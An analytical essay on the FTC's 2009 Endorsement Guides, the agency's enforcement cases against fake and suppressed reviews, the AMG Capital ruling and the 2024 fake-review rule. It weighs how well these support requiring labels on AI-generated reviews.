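# The FTC's 2009 Endorsement Guides as a Precedent for Labels on AI-Generated Reviews and Endorsements

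## What the FTC's 2009 guides required

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, including in advertising. In October 2009 it revised its guidance on endorsements and testimonials, which are advertising messages in which someone other than the seller appears to vouch for a product. The revised *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (the 2009 Guides) took effect on December 1, 2009, and replaced a version from 1980. That version predated blogs, message boards and social networks, where customers, and people posing as customers, post praise for products.

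Software can now write favorable reviews and endorsements in any quantity. One possible response is an authenticity label, a notice or machine-readable mark that shows readers or platforms whether AI produced a review, or whether a confirmed customer stands behind it. The 2009 Guides seem a natural precedent because people often remember them as the rule that made advertisers disclose fake or edited testimonials. Do they support requiring labels on AI-generated reviews, endorsements and user feedback? Which of their provisions still work when a convincing review costs almost nothing to write?

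The FTC's 2009 Endorsement Guides were guidance, not a rule, and carried no fines. They did not tell anyone to label fabricated testimonials as fake. Such testimonials were already unlawful because they were deceptive.

### A guide, with no fines attached

The 2009 Guides were the FTC's published interpretation of a statute. The FTC described them in a footnote as "advisory in nature" and said in its press release that they "are not binding law themselves". An FTC rule, such as the one it adopted on fake reviews in 2024, binds businesses directly, so breaking it is in itself illegal.

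To win in court, the FTC has to prove that an advertiser's conduct violated Section 5 of the FTC Act, which outlaws unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. Proving that the advertiser ignored the Guides is not enough. During the review, one commenter asked for a private right to sue over breaches of the Guides, with attorneys' fees. The agency replied in the FTC's *Guides* proposal (2008) that the Guides "do not, in and of themselves, create substantive law".

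The first press coverage left out most of this. Adweek's *FTC Could Put Bloggers in a Fine Mess* repeated a CNET report that bloggers who hid a paid review or a free product could face up to $11,000 in fines. Richard Cleland, an assistant director in the FTC's advertising division, denied it. In Adweek's *FTC Clarifies $11,000 Blogger Fines*, he described a worst case in which a blogger refuses to comply after a warning and the product then turns out to have a serious defect. Even then, the FTC would seek a cease-and-desist order, with no monetary penalty for a first violation. According to Adweek's *FTC Clarifies Blogger Guidelines*, $11,000 was what people used to pay for violating a federal court order that resulted from an FTC deception case. The FTC eventually stated in its own questions and answers, "There is no fine for not complying with an FTC guide."

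### How the FTC decides that something is deceptive

Since the Guides only interpret Section 5, everything in them depends on what "deceptive" means there. The FTC (1983) set out its test in a letter to Congress, the *Policy Statement on Deception*. First, a statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead, though the FTC need not show that it misled anyone. Second, the FTC judges this from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. Third, the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

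The reasonable consumer standard protects sellers from liability for unreasonable interpretations of their ads. For example, the FTC has said that selling "Danish pastry" baked in America is not deceptive. But if an ad has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller can be liable. The FTC also judges the ad as a whole, so accurate small print may not correct a false headline. In its later questions and answers, the FTC said it is enough for "a significant minority" of consumers to be misled.

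Two parts of the 1983 statement apply directly to reviews. First, the FTC generally leaves opinions alone, but it treats an opinion as actionable if the speaker does not honestly hold it or if it misrepresents its basis. Second, an omission is deceptive only if the missing information would have kept something else from misleading consumers. The FTC explicitly said that an omission can be lawful even when consumers would benefit from the information. An argument that Section 5 requires an AI label therefore has to show that leaving the label out gives readers a false belief that matters to their choice, which is more than showing that they would like to know a machine wrote the review.

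A made-up testimonial easily fails the test. The advertiser claims that a customer exists, used the product and liked it. These claims are false, reasonable readers believe them, and they are there to sell the product. The FTC reached conclusions of this kind long before blogs existed. Its list of litigated decisions on endorsements runs from a 1941 case against the Wilbert W. Haase Company, through R. J. Reynolds Tobacco in 1950, to Cliffdale Associates in 1984. The FTC's 2021 summary of what such cases had found unlawful included falsely claiming an endorsement by a third party.

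### What counts as an endorsement

The duties in the FTC's *Guides* apply only to endorsements. The *Guides* define an endorsement as an advertising message that consumers will probably take as the opinion, belief, finding or experience of someone other than the advertiser, even if the advertiser holds the same view. They give "testimonial" the same meaning.

Whether a message counts as an endorsement depends on how consumers understand it. A famous golfer who silently practises her drives in a commercial for golf balls is endorsing them. An entertainer who calls an exercise machine the most effective she has ever tried is also an endorser, even if she is reading from a script. An unknown announcer who speaks on behalf of a drug company is not an endorser, and neither are two women chatting about detergent in an obviously fictional supermarket scene. The Public Relations Society of America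 complained that such a subjective test creates uncertainty. The FTC replied that it had always defined endorsements this way, and that it also judges deception from the consumer's point of view.

Authorship has therefore never mattered. The FTC added the entertainer example to show that it is irrelevant whether a speaker uses a script or her own words. The test is whose experience the audience thinks it is hearing about, regardless of whether the speaker, a copywriter or a language model wrote the words.

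The definition also requires an *advertising* message. That was easy to establish in 1980, when the advertiser itself put the endorsement on television or in print. A blogger publishes her own post, and the FTC needed some way to tell a sponsored post from a happy customer's. Its question is whether, viewed objectively, the speaker acts independently or on behalf of the advertiser or its agent. The FTC listed facts that would help to answer it:

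- whether the advertiser or its agent pays the speaker
- whether the product came free
- the terms of any agreement
- how long the relationship has lasted
- whether the speaker has received products from this or similar advertisers before, or is likely to again
- what the goods are worth

The FTC gave the example of a woman who blogs that a new dog food has made her dog's coat softer. Her post is not an endorsement if she bought the bag, or if the store's computer printed her a coupon for a free trial bag based on her past purchases. It is an endorsement if she got the bag through a marketing program that regularly sends her products to review. BzzAgent, a company that ran such a program, argued that its members' posts should not count as endorsements because members are free to say what they like, or nothing. The FTC disagreed, reasoning that these programs exist to generate favorable talk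 and that an advertiser's lack of control over the exact words does not make the talk independent.

The 2009 Guides therefore do not cover most consumer reviews. A customer who pays for a product and praises it on a message board does not have to disclose anything. The Guides apply when the reviewer has a connection to the seller. In one of their examples, an employee of an electronics company praises its music player on an enthusiasts' forum without mentioning her job.

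### The prohibitions

Some of the requirements are prohibitions, and the FTC offered no disclosure that would excuse violating them. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. In the FTC's plain-language explanation, someone who was paid to try a product and thought it was terrible cannot say it is terrific. An endorser also cannot make a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly. For example, a company that fills a brochure with testimonials from satisfied users of a baldness cure must have scientific proof that the cure grows hair, and the testimonials do not count as that proof.

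Disclosure does not help with this last duty. Cleland's slides explaining the revision, *FTC Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising*, sum up another of the FTC's examples as "Disclosure does not cover all sins." In that example, a man in an advertisement reports that his cholesterol fell by 120 points, and the advertiser clearly states the average reduction from a good clinical study, 15 percent. The ad is still deceptive unless the advertiser can also show that the product is capable of the 120-point drop.

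If an ad represents that the endorser uses the product, the endorser must have been a genuine user when giving the endorsement. The advertiser may keep running the ad only while it has good reason to believe that the endorser still uses the product. An ad that shows an office worker trying five unmarked keyboards and choosing one probably doesn't represent that the worker uses the chosen keyboard, so these requirements would not apply. Cleland illustrated the opposite case with a message about an infomercial for a hormone product, in which the marketer wrote "We all know they didn't take our brand" about three people with a suitable history. The plan was to film them, feed them questions, and shoot a second edition later.

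The 2009 guides let advertisers reword an endorsement, and required the endorser's exact words only if the ad claimed to use them. Advertisers could not quote an endorsement out of context or reword it in a way that distorted the endorser's opinion or experience. A film studio, for example, could quote a line from a review if the line fairly reflected the substance of what the critic wrote. The guides did not require advertisers to disclose that they had edited a testimonial, but disclosure did not make a distorting edit lawful.

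### The disclosures

The Guides' closest equivalent to a "this is not real" label is a rule about the people shown in ads. If an ad represents, directly or by implication, that it shows actual consumers, the advertiser should use actual consumers in both sound and picture, or clearly disclose that the people shown are not actual consumers. The rule covers a breakfast-cereal commercial that looks like hidden-camera footage from a cafeteria, even if the words "hidden camera" never appear, because viewers will think they are watching real patrons. This provision was already in the FTC's 1980 text. The disclosure does not allow the ad to portray an experience that nobody had, because anything the ad presents as an endorsement must still reflect honest experience.

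The 2009 revision made its biggest change to the rules on advertised results. When a customer in an ad describes a central benefit of the product, the FTC assumes that viewers will probably expect about the same results. Under the 1980 version, an advertiser who couldn't prove that expectation was accurate could rely on a disclaimer such as "results not typical". The FTC withdrew this safe harbor after consumer tests suggested that such disclaimers have little effect. Since then, an advertiser without that proof should disclose what buyers can generally expect, with evidence for the figure. In the FTC's example, three homeowners report saving $100, $125 and $150 a month with a heat pump, but fewer than a fifth of buyers save even $100. A suitable disclosure would be "the average homeowner saves $35 per month". Some ads don't need this disclosure because viewers don't take them as a forecast,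 such as a casino ad showing a $100,000 slot-machine winner or a studio ad showing three people praising a movie as they leave the theater.

The last disclosure concerns material connections, which are ties between endorser and seller that would change how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. A tie must be disclosed if the audience would not expect it. A film star who praises a food in a commercial need not mention a million-dollar fee, because viewers assume she is paid. A tennis player who praises her eye surgeon on a talk show must disclose that the clinic pays her to do it, and a doctor who recommends an anti-snoring product must disclose that he owns part of the company that sells it. On blogs and social networks, where such ties are harder to see, the FTC put the primary duty to disclose on the endorser and told advertisers to advise and monitor their endorsers.

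The FTC did not require specific wording for disclosures. It said that "Company X gave me this product to try" was enough, and that "#ad" might be enough on Twitter. A single notice on a blog's home page was not enough, because people can reach individual reviews without seeing it. A button marked "disclosure" was not enough either, because few visitors would click it.

### The duties applied to one dieter

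A slightly altered version of an FTC example about a fictional diet shake, WeightAway, shows how the duties combine. A woman truthfully tells the company that she drank two shakes a day, ate only raw vegetables, exercised hard for six hours daily, and went from 250 pounds to 140 in six months. The company shortens this to "I lost 110 pounds in six months with WeightAway", hires an actor to speak the line as if she were the customer, and pays the woman for her story.

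The ad is an endorsement because viewers will take the line as a customer's experience, whoever speaks it. The woman did use the shakes, so the ad meets the requirement of real use. If the ad implies that she still uses them, the company must also have good reason to think so. The company also needs proof that WeightAway causes substantial weight loss.

Trimming a quotation is lawful, but this cut removes the vegetables and the gym and so misrepresents how she lost the weight. Under the text of the Guides, that is a distortion that no notice can correct, so the company has to restore those details. Once it does, it doesn't also need to state typical results, because in the FTC's view a viewer who hears the full regimen is unlikely to expect the same from ordinary use. A vague "together with diet and exercise" would not be enough. If the company had instead run a short line that was faithful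 to her story, it would have needed to add what users generally achieve, such as "most women who use WeightAway for six months lose at least 15 pounds".

The company must clearly disclose that the actor is not the customer. It must also disclose the payment if it promised it in exchange for the endorsement, since viewers do not expect an unknown dieter to be paid. But in an FTC example about restaurant diners filmed by a hidden camera, the advertiser need not disclose payment that the diners heard about only after they had given their opinions.

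A lawful version of the ad might thus carry notices about the actor and the money. The testimonial is real, so neither notice marks it as fake. If the woman had never existed, the notice about the actor would still be accurate, and the figure for the average user might be too. The ad would still be deceptive, because no customer would have had the experience it presented.

### The objections of 2008 and 2009

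The FTC received 22 comments in a first round in 2007 and 17 more on the draft it published in November 2008. Nearly all of the 17, most of them from trade associations, criticized or questioned the changes.

Many commenters thought it was too early to write about new media. The Promotion Marketing Association pointed to the "near-endless" variety of relationships between bloggers and companies. The Direct Marketing Association wanted the old approach to continue until someone had demonstrated a market failure. Others predicted that bloggers would stop writing for fear of liability and that advertisers would stay away, ending the funding that had just begun to reach a new medium. The Interactive Advertising Bureau and the US Chamber of Commerce asked the FTC to defer to industry self-regulation. As an example, commenters could cite the ethics code of the Word of Mouth Marketing Association,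 which already called on people who promote products to disclose their ties to marketers.

The FTC mainly replied that the Guides neither expanded nor limited anyone's liability. It said it could already challenge a deceptive blog post under Section 5, so removing the examples would only deprive advertisers of guidance. It answered the concern about a chilling effect by noting that the commenters had supplied no evidence, that forecasters expected spending on social media marketing to grow from $1.35 billion in 2007 to $3.7 billion by 2011, and that these media depend on readers' trust. It welcomed the industry's self-regulatory codes but argued that they work best with law enforcement behind them.

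The reply about evidence was only partly convincing, because the FTC acknowledged soon afterwards that it had not been getting complaints about deceptive blogs and that many bloggers and advertisers already disclosed their ties. This supports the Direct Marketing Association's view of the size of the problem in 2009. The argument that nothing had changed is sound for material connections and fake customers. It is weaker for typical results, where the FTC had described some of its revisions as "substantive changes" and a disclaimer that had protected advertisers for almost thirty years no longer did. If the FTC was only explaining duties that advertisers already had, the 2009 guides also offer little precedent for AI labels that would create a new duty.

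Advertising and marketing trade groups also objected on behalf of celebrities, arguing that performers under contract must read their script and cannot check its claims. The FTC answered that anyone paid for an endorsement is responsible for making sure the words reflect an honest opinion. It did not expect celebrities to become experts on the product, though they might have to ask the advertiser what its claims were based on.

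Commenters argued that if a dieter really lost 50 pounds, forcing the advertiser to find and print an average result, or to drop her story, would burden truthful speech in violation of the First Amendment. The FTC answered that a true statement can leave a false impression, and that misleading commercial speech has no constitutional protection. The Guides called for a disclosure only where the ad would mislead without one. This is a respectable defense of the 2009 disclosures, but it depends entirely on the false impression. It would justify a notice on a testimonial that readers wrongly take to be a customer's, but it does not clearly justify a label on an honest review whose author used software to help with the wording.

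## How the guides were enforced from 2009 to 2023

The 2009 Guides could not be enforced on their own, so the FTC applied them through Section 5, one company at a time. New York State had already settled with Lifestyle Lift, a chain of cosmetic surgery clinics whose employees had posed as happy patients on message boards, in July 2009, three months before the FTC published its revision. *Attorney General Cuomo Secures Settlement With Plastic Surgery Franchise* (2009) quotes an email asking staff to spend a slow Friday posting "as a satisfied client" and another telling an employee to "Put your wig and skirt on" and describe a great experience. The company had also built websites that looked independent and had written or edited the customer comments on them. It paid the state $300,000 in penalties and costs.

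The FTC soon brought cases over much the same conduct. In two of them, the companies paid nothing.

### From complaint to order

An FTC case begins with an investigation, during which the agency can compel companies to hand over records such as sales data. If the commissioners have "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law, and think a case would serve the public interest, they vote to issue a complaint. The complaint is only an accusation, and it opens a hearing before an administrative law judge at the agency. The most the FTC can win there is a cease-and-desist order, which tells the company to stop.

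Every company the FTC pursued in the cases below settled. In an administrative settlement, the company signs a consent order, in which it admits nothing and promises not to repeat the conduct. The FTC publishes the agreement, takes public comments for 30 days and then votes on whether to make it final. Once final, the order has the force of law for that company, and each breach can bring a civil penalty. A company therefore ordinarily faced a penalty only if it deceived people again after signing an order. The FTC gave the maximum as $16,000 per violation in 2011 and $50,120 by 2023.

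The first case the FTC brought in connection with the revised Guides had a light outcome. Reverb Communications was a public relations agency that worked for game developers and often took a percentage of their sales. According to the FTC, its employees rated their clients' games highly on Apple's iTunes store and left comments such as "ONE of the BEST", as if they were ordinary players. The final order, which the FTC approved in 2010, required Reverb and its owner, Tracie Snitker, to take the reviews down and disclose such ties in future. They paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, as The Mac Observer reported in *Reverb Strikes FTC Deal Over Bogus iTunes Reviews*. Snitker, whose main cost seems to have been legal fees, called the matter frivolous and said she had settled to avoid spending more money and laying off employees to fight it.

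The FTC had a faster way to get money under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which let it skip the administrative hearing and ask a federal court for an injunction. For decades, many appeals courts also let trial judges use that provision to order refunds or make a company give up its profits. The FTC had to connect these sums, which were not fines, to what customers had lost or what the company had gained.

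### What companies paid

The sums varied widely, and they did not track how blatant the deception was.

| Company | Year announced | What the FTC alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverb Communications | 2010 | Agency staff reviewed clients' games while posing as ordinary players | None |
| Legacy Learning Systems | 2011 | Marketers on commission posed as independent reviewers of guitar lessons | $250,000 |
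| Cure Encapsulations | 2019 | The seller bought made-up Amazon reviews for a weight-loss pill | $50,000 of a $12.8 million judgment, plus certain unpaid taxes |
| Devumi | 2019 | The company sold fake followers, subscribers, views and likes | $250,000 of a $2.5 million judgment |
| Sunday Riley Skincare | 2019 | The chief executive and staff posted reviews from fake accounts | None |
| Fashion Nova | 2022 | The retailer held back reviews below four stars | $4.2 million |
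| Bountiful | 2023 | The company attached new supplements to the reviews of older ones | $600,000 |

Cure Encapsulations and Devumi's owner paid only a small part of the large judgments against them. The FTC suspended the rest on condition that they had been truthful about their finances. Cure Encapsulations' cash payment was about 0.4 percent of its judgment. The FTC alleged that the owner of Cure Encapsulations had told the operator of amazonverifiedreviews.com that the company's pill needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell. He had to email his customers about the FTC's allegations that the pill's advertised effects were false or unproven. He also had to tell Amazon which reviews he had bought, which at least gave Amazon a chance to remove them.

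Devumi sold fake followers rather than reviews. Its customers, among them actors, athletes and law firm partners, used the followers to look more popular than they were. The FTC charged Devumi with supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. Under this doctrine, someone who gives others the tools to deceive can also violate Section 5.

Fashion Nova and Bountiful paid the most of any companies for manipulating reviews, though neither had invented any. The FTC alleged that Fashion Nova's software automatically posted four- and five-star reviews and held the rest for approval, and that from late 2015 to November 2019 the company did not approve hundreds of thousands of the held reviews. Amazon lets sellers put different sizes or flavors of one product on a single page with a shared star rating. Bountiful used this feature to join new supplements to established ones with different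 formulas. Sales "spiked the second we variated the pages", according to an internal email. The FTC returned most of Bountiful's payment to buyers, sending 32,689 checks worth more than $527,000, or about $16 each.

Only three of these seven cases (Reverb, Legacy Learning and Sunday Riley) depended on a hidden material connection, and two of those three ended without payment. The other four concerned fabrication, suppression, borrowed ratings and fake popularity, and no disclosure of the kind the Guides described would have made those practices lawful. The enforcement record is therefore a weaker precedent for a disclosure duty than the list of cases suggests.

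Legacy Learning is the closest of the three to a pure disclosure case. It recruited marketers to praise its guitar DVDs in articles and blog posts, and paid them a commission on each sale. The FTC put the resulting sales at more than $5 million. The company had to pay $250,000. It also had to check its 50 highest-earning marketers and a random sample of 50 others every month, and report to the FTC on whether they disclosed their commissions. This set up regular inspections, but only of one company's marketers.

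### The argument over Sunday Riley

The sharpest dispute within the FTC over enforcement concerned a cosmetics brand named after Sunday Riley, who ran it. According to the FTC, Riley and her managers posted reviews on the retailer Sephora's website between November 2015 and August 2017. In a July 2016 email, she told employees to each set up three accounts under different identities, always give five stars and "dislike" negative reviews until the site removed them. When Sephora deleted some of the fake reviews, employees suspected that it had identified them by their IP addresses, and the company bought a service to hide those addresses.

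The settlement barred Riley and her company from misrepresenting reviewers and required them to instruct employees about disclosure. It included no payment, refunds or admission of wrongdoing. Commissioners Rohit Chopra and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter voted against it in 2019 and again when the FTC finalized it in November 2020. In their first dissent, quoted in Fortune (2019), they asked readers to consider "the cost-benefit analysis that a firm might undertake" before faking reviews.

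Suppose a firm expects to gain G from fake reviews and thinks there is a probability p that the FTC will act and impose a cost C. It can expect to profit whenever G is greater than p × C. Legacy Learning paid less than 5 percent of the sales at issue, so even a firm certain of getting caught (p = 1) would come out ahead if its profit margin was higher than that, leaving aside legal fees and damage to its reputation. Sunday Riley paid nothing, so those were the only deterrents in its case.

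In his *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2020), Chopra argued that p was also small. After Sephora deleted reviews, the staff only got better at hiding, and the scheme became public because a whistleblower described it on Reddit. He also argued that the FTC could have estimated the company's gains. Research had found that a product's conversion rate, the share of visitors who buy, can rise by as much as 270 percent as the product accumulates reviews. Courts had allowed the FTC to start from total revenue and leave companies to show which sales were untainted. And the FTC had obtained money from Legacy Learning even though the DVDs worked as advertised, outsiders had written the reviews, and some had carried disclosures.

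The three commissioners in the majority, Simons, Phillips and Wilson, replied in *In re Sunday Riley Modern Skincare, LLC* (2020) that to win money, the FTC needs a legal basis for showing consumer injury or ill-gotten gains. That is simple when buyers receive nothing of value, but Sunday Riley's buyers got real cosmetics, and working out how many sales the reviews had caused might cost more than it was worth. They pointed out that the order bound Riley personally, that each breach could cost up to $42,530, and that a company under an order also risks lawsuits, damage to its reputation and the loss of business partners. They added that deterrence comes from a campaign of cases rather than any single order.

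The majority was right that the law tied payment to consumers' losses or the company's gains, not to how badly the company had behaved. Its argument that these amounts could not be estimated was less persuasive, because Legacy Learning's buyers had also received a working product. On deterrence, Simons and colleagues cited two pieces of press and legal commentary suggesting that companies would take notice. Chopra replied that Sephora still sold the brand and that United Airlines still promoted it as its skincare partner. His evidence concerned one firm's reputation, and neither side had measured what other firms did.

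Sunday Riley and Lifestyle Lift both needed employees to write their fake reviews, and employees can keep emails and talk. A seller who has a language model write the reviews needs few helpers or none, so fewer people can report the scheme and investigators have fewer instructions to find. Language models may therefore lower p, the chance of being caught, even if the law and the penalty stay the same.

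### What the Supreme Court took away

On April 22, 2021, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that Section 13(b) does not let the FTC obtain refunds or profits. The case concerned payday lending, not reviews. A lower court had ordered the lender, Scott Tucker, to pay $1.27 billion, according to Justia's *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021).

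The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) summarizes the Supreme Court's reasoning. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act mentions only injunctions, and it applies where someone "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which suggests it is meant to stop future harm rather than repair past harm. A few years later, Congress passed Section 19, which allows monetary relief under certain conditions. The justices thought it very unlikely that Congress would have written those conditions if the FTC could already get the money without them.

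That left the FTC with the slower route for a first violation of Section 5. It had to finish the administrative case, wait for the cease-and-desist order to become final, and then sue in federal court under Section 19. There it had to prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

This extra test is easier for the FTC to meet with fabricated reviews than with missing disclosures. Someone who invents customers cannot plausibly claim not to have known it was dishonest. A blogger who doesn't mention a free sample, or puts the notice where few readers will see it, has a much better defense. The ruling therefore weakened the FTC most in cases about missing disclosures. A labeling requirement for AI-written reviews would probably be similarly hard to enforce if it rested on Section 5 alone, since it is hard to accuse an honest customer of fraud for using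 software to tidy up her sentences.

Some companies still agreed to pay after the ruling. Fashion Nova and Bountiful both did so in administrative settlements. Companies can agree to terms that the FTC would struggle to win at trial, though commissioners disagreed about how far the agency could push this. *Consumer Redress Amount Doesn't Add Up*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, describes a settlement with Resident Home in a case that did not involve endorsements. Commissioners Phillips and Wilson objected that the sum exceeded any reasonable estimate of consumers' losses and amounted to a penalty, which Section 19 forbids. The majority thought the section allowed it. Settlements work best with established companies that want the matter closed. It is harder to get money from a seller who refuses to settle, or who has moved the money by the time a second lawsuit ends.

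### The notices of penalty offenses

The FTC next turned to a little-used power in Section 5(m)(1)(B) of the FTC Act. It lets the agency seek civil penalties from a company that was never under an order, if the company knowingly does something the FTC has already found unlawful in a case against someone else. To establish that knowledge, the FTC sends the company a notice describing the earlier decisions. In his 2020 dissent, Chopra had recommended using the power against fake reviews. He had also published a paper in favor of reviving it with Samuel Levine, who later directed the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection.

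In October 2021 the FTC (2021), by a 5–0 vote, sent notices about endorsements to more than 700 companies and warned of penalties of up to $43,792 per violation. The practices it warned against included misrepresenting whether an endorser uses the product and failing to disclose an unexpected material connection. The recipients included large retailers, top advertisers and major advertising agencies, and the FTC stressed that it was not accusing any of them of wrongdoing.

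The notices meant that a first offense could now be expensive for those companies. But the notices bound only companies that the FTC could show knew of the earlier decisions, and a list of the biggest advertisers leaves out many small sellers like Cure Encapsulations, as well as individual influencers.

The earlier finding also has to come from an order that the FTC issued after a contested case, so none of its consent orders over online reviews could support a notice. After more than a decade of settlements, the FTC still had to base its warning on older litigated decisions, such as *Cliffdale Associates* from 1984, in which it had condemned endorsements that looked independent but came from the seller's paid agents. This would be a serious obstacle for an AI label, because a notice can attach penalties to old findings but cannot create a new duty, and the finding that undisclosed payment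 deceives readers does not establish that undisclosed use of AI also deceives them.

The notices also came too late for the two cases that followed. Fashion Nova's alleged conduct ended in 2019, and Bountiful's took place in 2020 and 2021. Both companies paid money for consumers rather than civil penalties. In autumn 2022 the FTC instead started work on a binding rule that would carry penalties for first offenses.

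### How many endorsers disclosed

We can learn little from settlements about the many people the FTC never contacted. *Endorsements on Social Media* (2018), by Arunesh Mathur, Arvind Narayanan and Marshini Chetty, examined more than 500,000 YouTube videos and 2.1 million Pinterest pins to find those with affiliate links, which earn the poster a commission when a viewer buys. Only about 10 percent of this affiliate content had any disclosure, although the FTC had settled with Legacy Learning over undisclosed commissions in 2011.

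Disclosure was also low in Europe. In February 2024 the European Commission published the results of a sweep in which national consumer authorities checked 576 influencers. Of these, 97 percent posted commercial content, but only one in five systematically disclosed it. European law differs from the law the FTC enforces, but it also requires advertising to be recognizable. The European figure counts influencers and the earlier one counts posts, so they are not directly comparable. Neither study had a comparison group that could isolate the effect of enforcement, and compliance might have been even lower without the Guides.

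Still, this is a poor result, since someone who is paid to recommend a blender can comply by typing a few words. Most people probably either did not know about the duty or did not expect anyone to check, and the slow pace of enforcement supports the second possibility. The FTC brought its first case over fake paid reviews on an independent retail site in 2019, more than nine years after the revised Guides took effect. It brought its first case over suppressed reviews in 2022 and its first over borrowed reviews in 2023.

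States could collect penalties for a first offense, but they did not fill the gap in federal enforcement. New York's yearlong "Operation Clean Turf", for which investigators set up a fictitious yogurt shop in Brooklyn, ended in settlements with 19 companies in 2013. The settlements totaled just over $350,000 (Niland, 2013, *Ripping Up the Astroturf*), or roughly $18,000 per company.

An AI label that reviewers had to apply themselves would be harder to enforce than the notices disclosing affiliate commissions were. Mathur and his colleagues could find undisclosed affiliate marketing because the links were visible. A review polished or invented by a language model ordinarily contains no such link, so outsiders could not easily count how many people failed to label their reviews, and the FTC could not easily choose whom to pursue.

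## The 2024 rule on fake reviews and its first cases

In 2022 the FTC could order a company to stop faking reviews, but it had trouble making the company pay. That autumn it began drafting a binding rule (the 2024 Rule), mainly to fix this. In the agency's view, Section 5 already prohibited everything the rule bans, so the rule only added new remedies. It took effect on October 21, 2024.

### Why the FTC wanted a binding rule

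In its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), the FTC justified the rule largely by the money it would let the agency recover. Consumers' losses from fake reviews are hard to measure, as the Sunday Riley dispute had shown, and without a measurable loss a company could break the law and owe nothing. The rule allows civil penalties, which a court can impose without an estimate of harm.

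The rule also makes it easier for the FTC to seek refunds, because the agency can do so in a single federal lawsuit when a company breaks one of its rules. Without a rule violation, *AMG Capital* had left the agency needing two cases and proof of dishonest or fraudulent conduct. Only a small portion of its earlier review cases had involved a rule that allowed the single lawsuit.

Rules of this kind are slow to write because the FTC has to define the banned practices specifically, show that they are prevalent, explain why they are unfair or deceptive, and assess the economic effects. For this rule, it published a first notice in November 2022, a draft in July 2023 and the final text in August 2024, after 142 relevant comments and two hearing sessions. To show that fake reviews were prevalent, it cited court cases, statistics from review platforms, academic research and press reports that generative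 AI had made such reviews easier to write. Its best evidence of review suppression came from an investigation of Yotpo, a company that managed reviews for online shops, which found that more than 4,500 of its merchants were automatically publishing only four- and five-star reviews.

The FTC would have to meet the same requirements to mandate AI labels by this route. It would need evidence that unlabeled AI-written reviews deceive readers even when the reviews are genuine, and that this deception is widespread. The 2024 record does not contain that evidence. In it, the FTC treated AI as a cheap way to produce large numbers of realistic fakes, which is a reason to punish fakes more heavily. It made no finding about honest customers who use software to write their reviews.

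The hearing was mostly about costs. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association with more than 700 members, argued that compliance would be expensive and submitted two surveys of its members. Eighteen members answered the first and nineteen the second, and few of them gave a figure. The judge who ran the hearing concluded that the evidence did not establish whether the costs would be minimal. The FTC's high estimate for small businesses was about $861 million, which assumes that 25.71 million of them each spend an hour on the rule at $33.48 an hour. The agency expected most to spend nothing, because the rule has no reporting or recordkeeping requirements and a business that does not fake or hide reviews has little to change. That reasoning would not apply to a labeling mandate, which would impose a requirement on every honest reviewer who used AI, or on the sites that publish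 their reviews.

### What the rule bans

The prohibitions fall into six groups, and they differ in what a business has to know before it breaks them.

| Practice | Knowledge needed for a violation |
|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling a fake review or testimonial | None stated |
| Buying a fake review of one's own business or products, or spreading a fake testimonial about them | Knew or should have known it was fake |
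| Getting fake reviews from staff, agents or their immediate relatives for posting on other sites | Knew or should have known they were fake |
| Rewarding reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative | None stated |
| Reviewing one's own business, as an officer or manager, without disclosing the tie | None stated |
| Spreading an insider's testimonial without disclosure | Knew or should have known of the tie |
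| Asking staff, agents or relatives for reviews that then appear without disclosure | None, if the officer or manager discouraged disclosure or gave no instruction to disclose; otherwise, knew or should have known that the disclosure was missing |
| Passing off a site or organization one controls as an independent source of opinions | None stated |
| Silencing reviewers with groundless legal threats, physical threats, intimidation or false public accusations | For accusations, knew they were false or was reckless about it |
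| Implying that a site shows most or all of its reviews while hiding the negative ones | None stated |
| Selling or buying fake followers, likes or views for commercial use | Knew or should have known they were fake |

The rule's central ban covers fake reviews, which materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether the reviewer used or otherwise had experience with the product, or what that experience was. A star rating with no text counts as a review. The draft would have banned any review by a person who does not exist, and trade groups objected that this would ban satire. The FTC then limited the ban to material misrepresentations, partly to avoid banning virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that some brands use in marketing. The test does not depend on who or what wrote the review, and the FTC said that the rule covers AI-generated reviews.

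The ban covers fake reviews written by real people. A company that employs one genuine customer to write fifty reviews under different names has created fake reviews, and a broker who supplies them for a fee has sold them. But a customer who takes money for an honest review does not violate the rule.

The ban on paying for reviews that express a particular sentiment covers implied conditions as well as explicit ones. Two trade groups defended messages with implied conditions, such as one offering a $5 coupon to diners who would tell a steakhouse how much they had loved their visit. The FTC cited their examples as messages businesses should not send, because customers could reasonably think that only praise would earn the coupon. A business may say "Write a review and receive a discount." Several commenters asked the FTC to permit payment for positive reviews if the reviews disclosed it. The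 FTC refused, writing, "No disclosure can adequately cure a false review." It reasoned partly that many shoppers look only at the average star rating and would never see the disclosure, and partly that some paid reviewers would praise products they disliked.

Disclosure does make insider reviews permissible. An employee may praise her company's blender without giving her name, as long as she makes the tie clear with a phrase such as "my employer's product". The insider provisions are the closest the rule comes to a labeling requirement. The notice must be unavoidable online, so a link or an icon that readers have to hover over is not enough. The FTC narrowed the provisions considerably after companies complained that they could not keep track of their employees' distant relatives. The only relatives now covered are spouses, parents, children and siblings, and a business is not liable merely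 because an employee posts an unsolicited review.

The provision on seller-run sites targets companies that set up supposedly independent review sites or award themselves seals of approval from organizations they control. Retailers pointed out that the draft might have outlawed the customer review sections of their own shops, and the FTC excluded consumer reviews from the provision.

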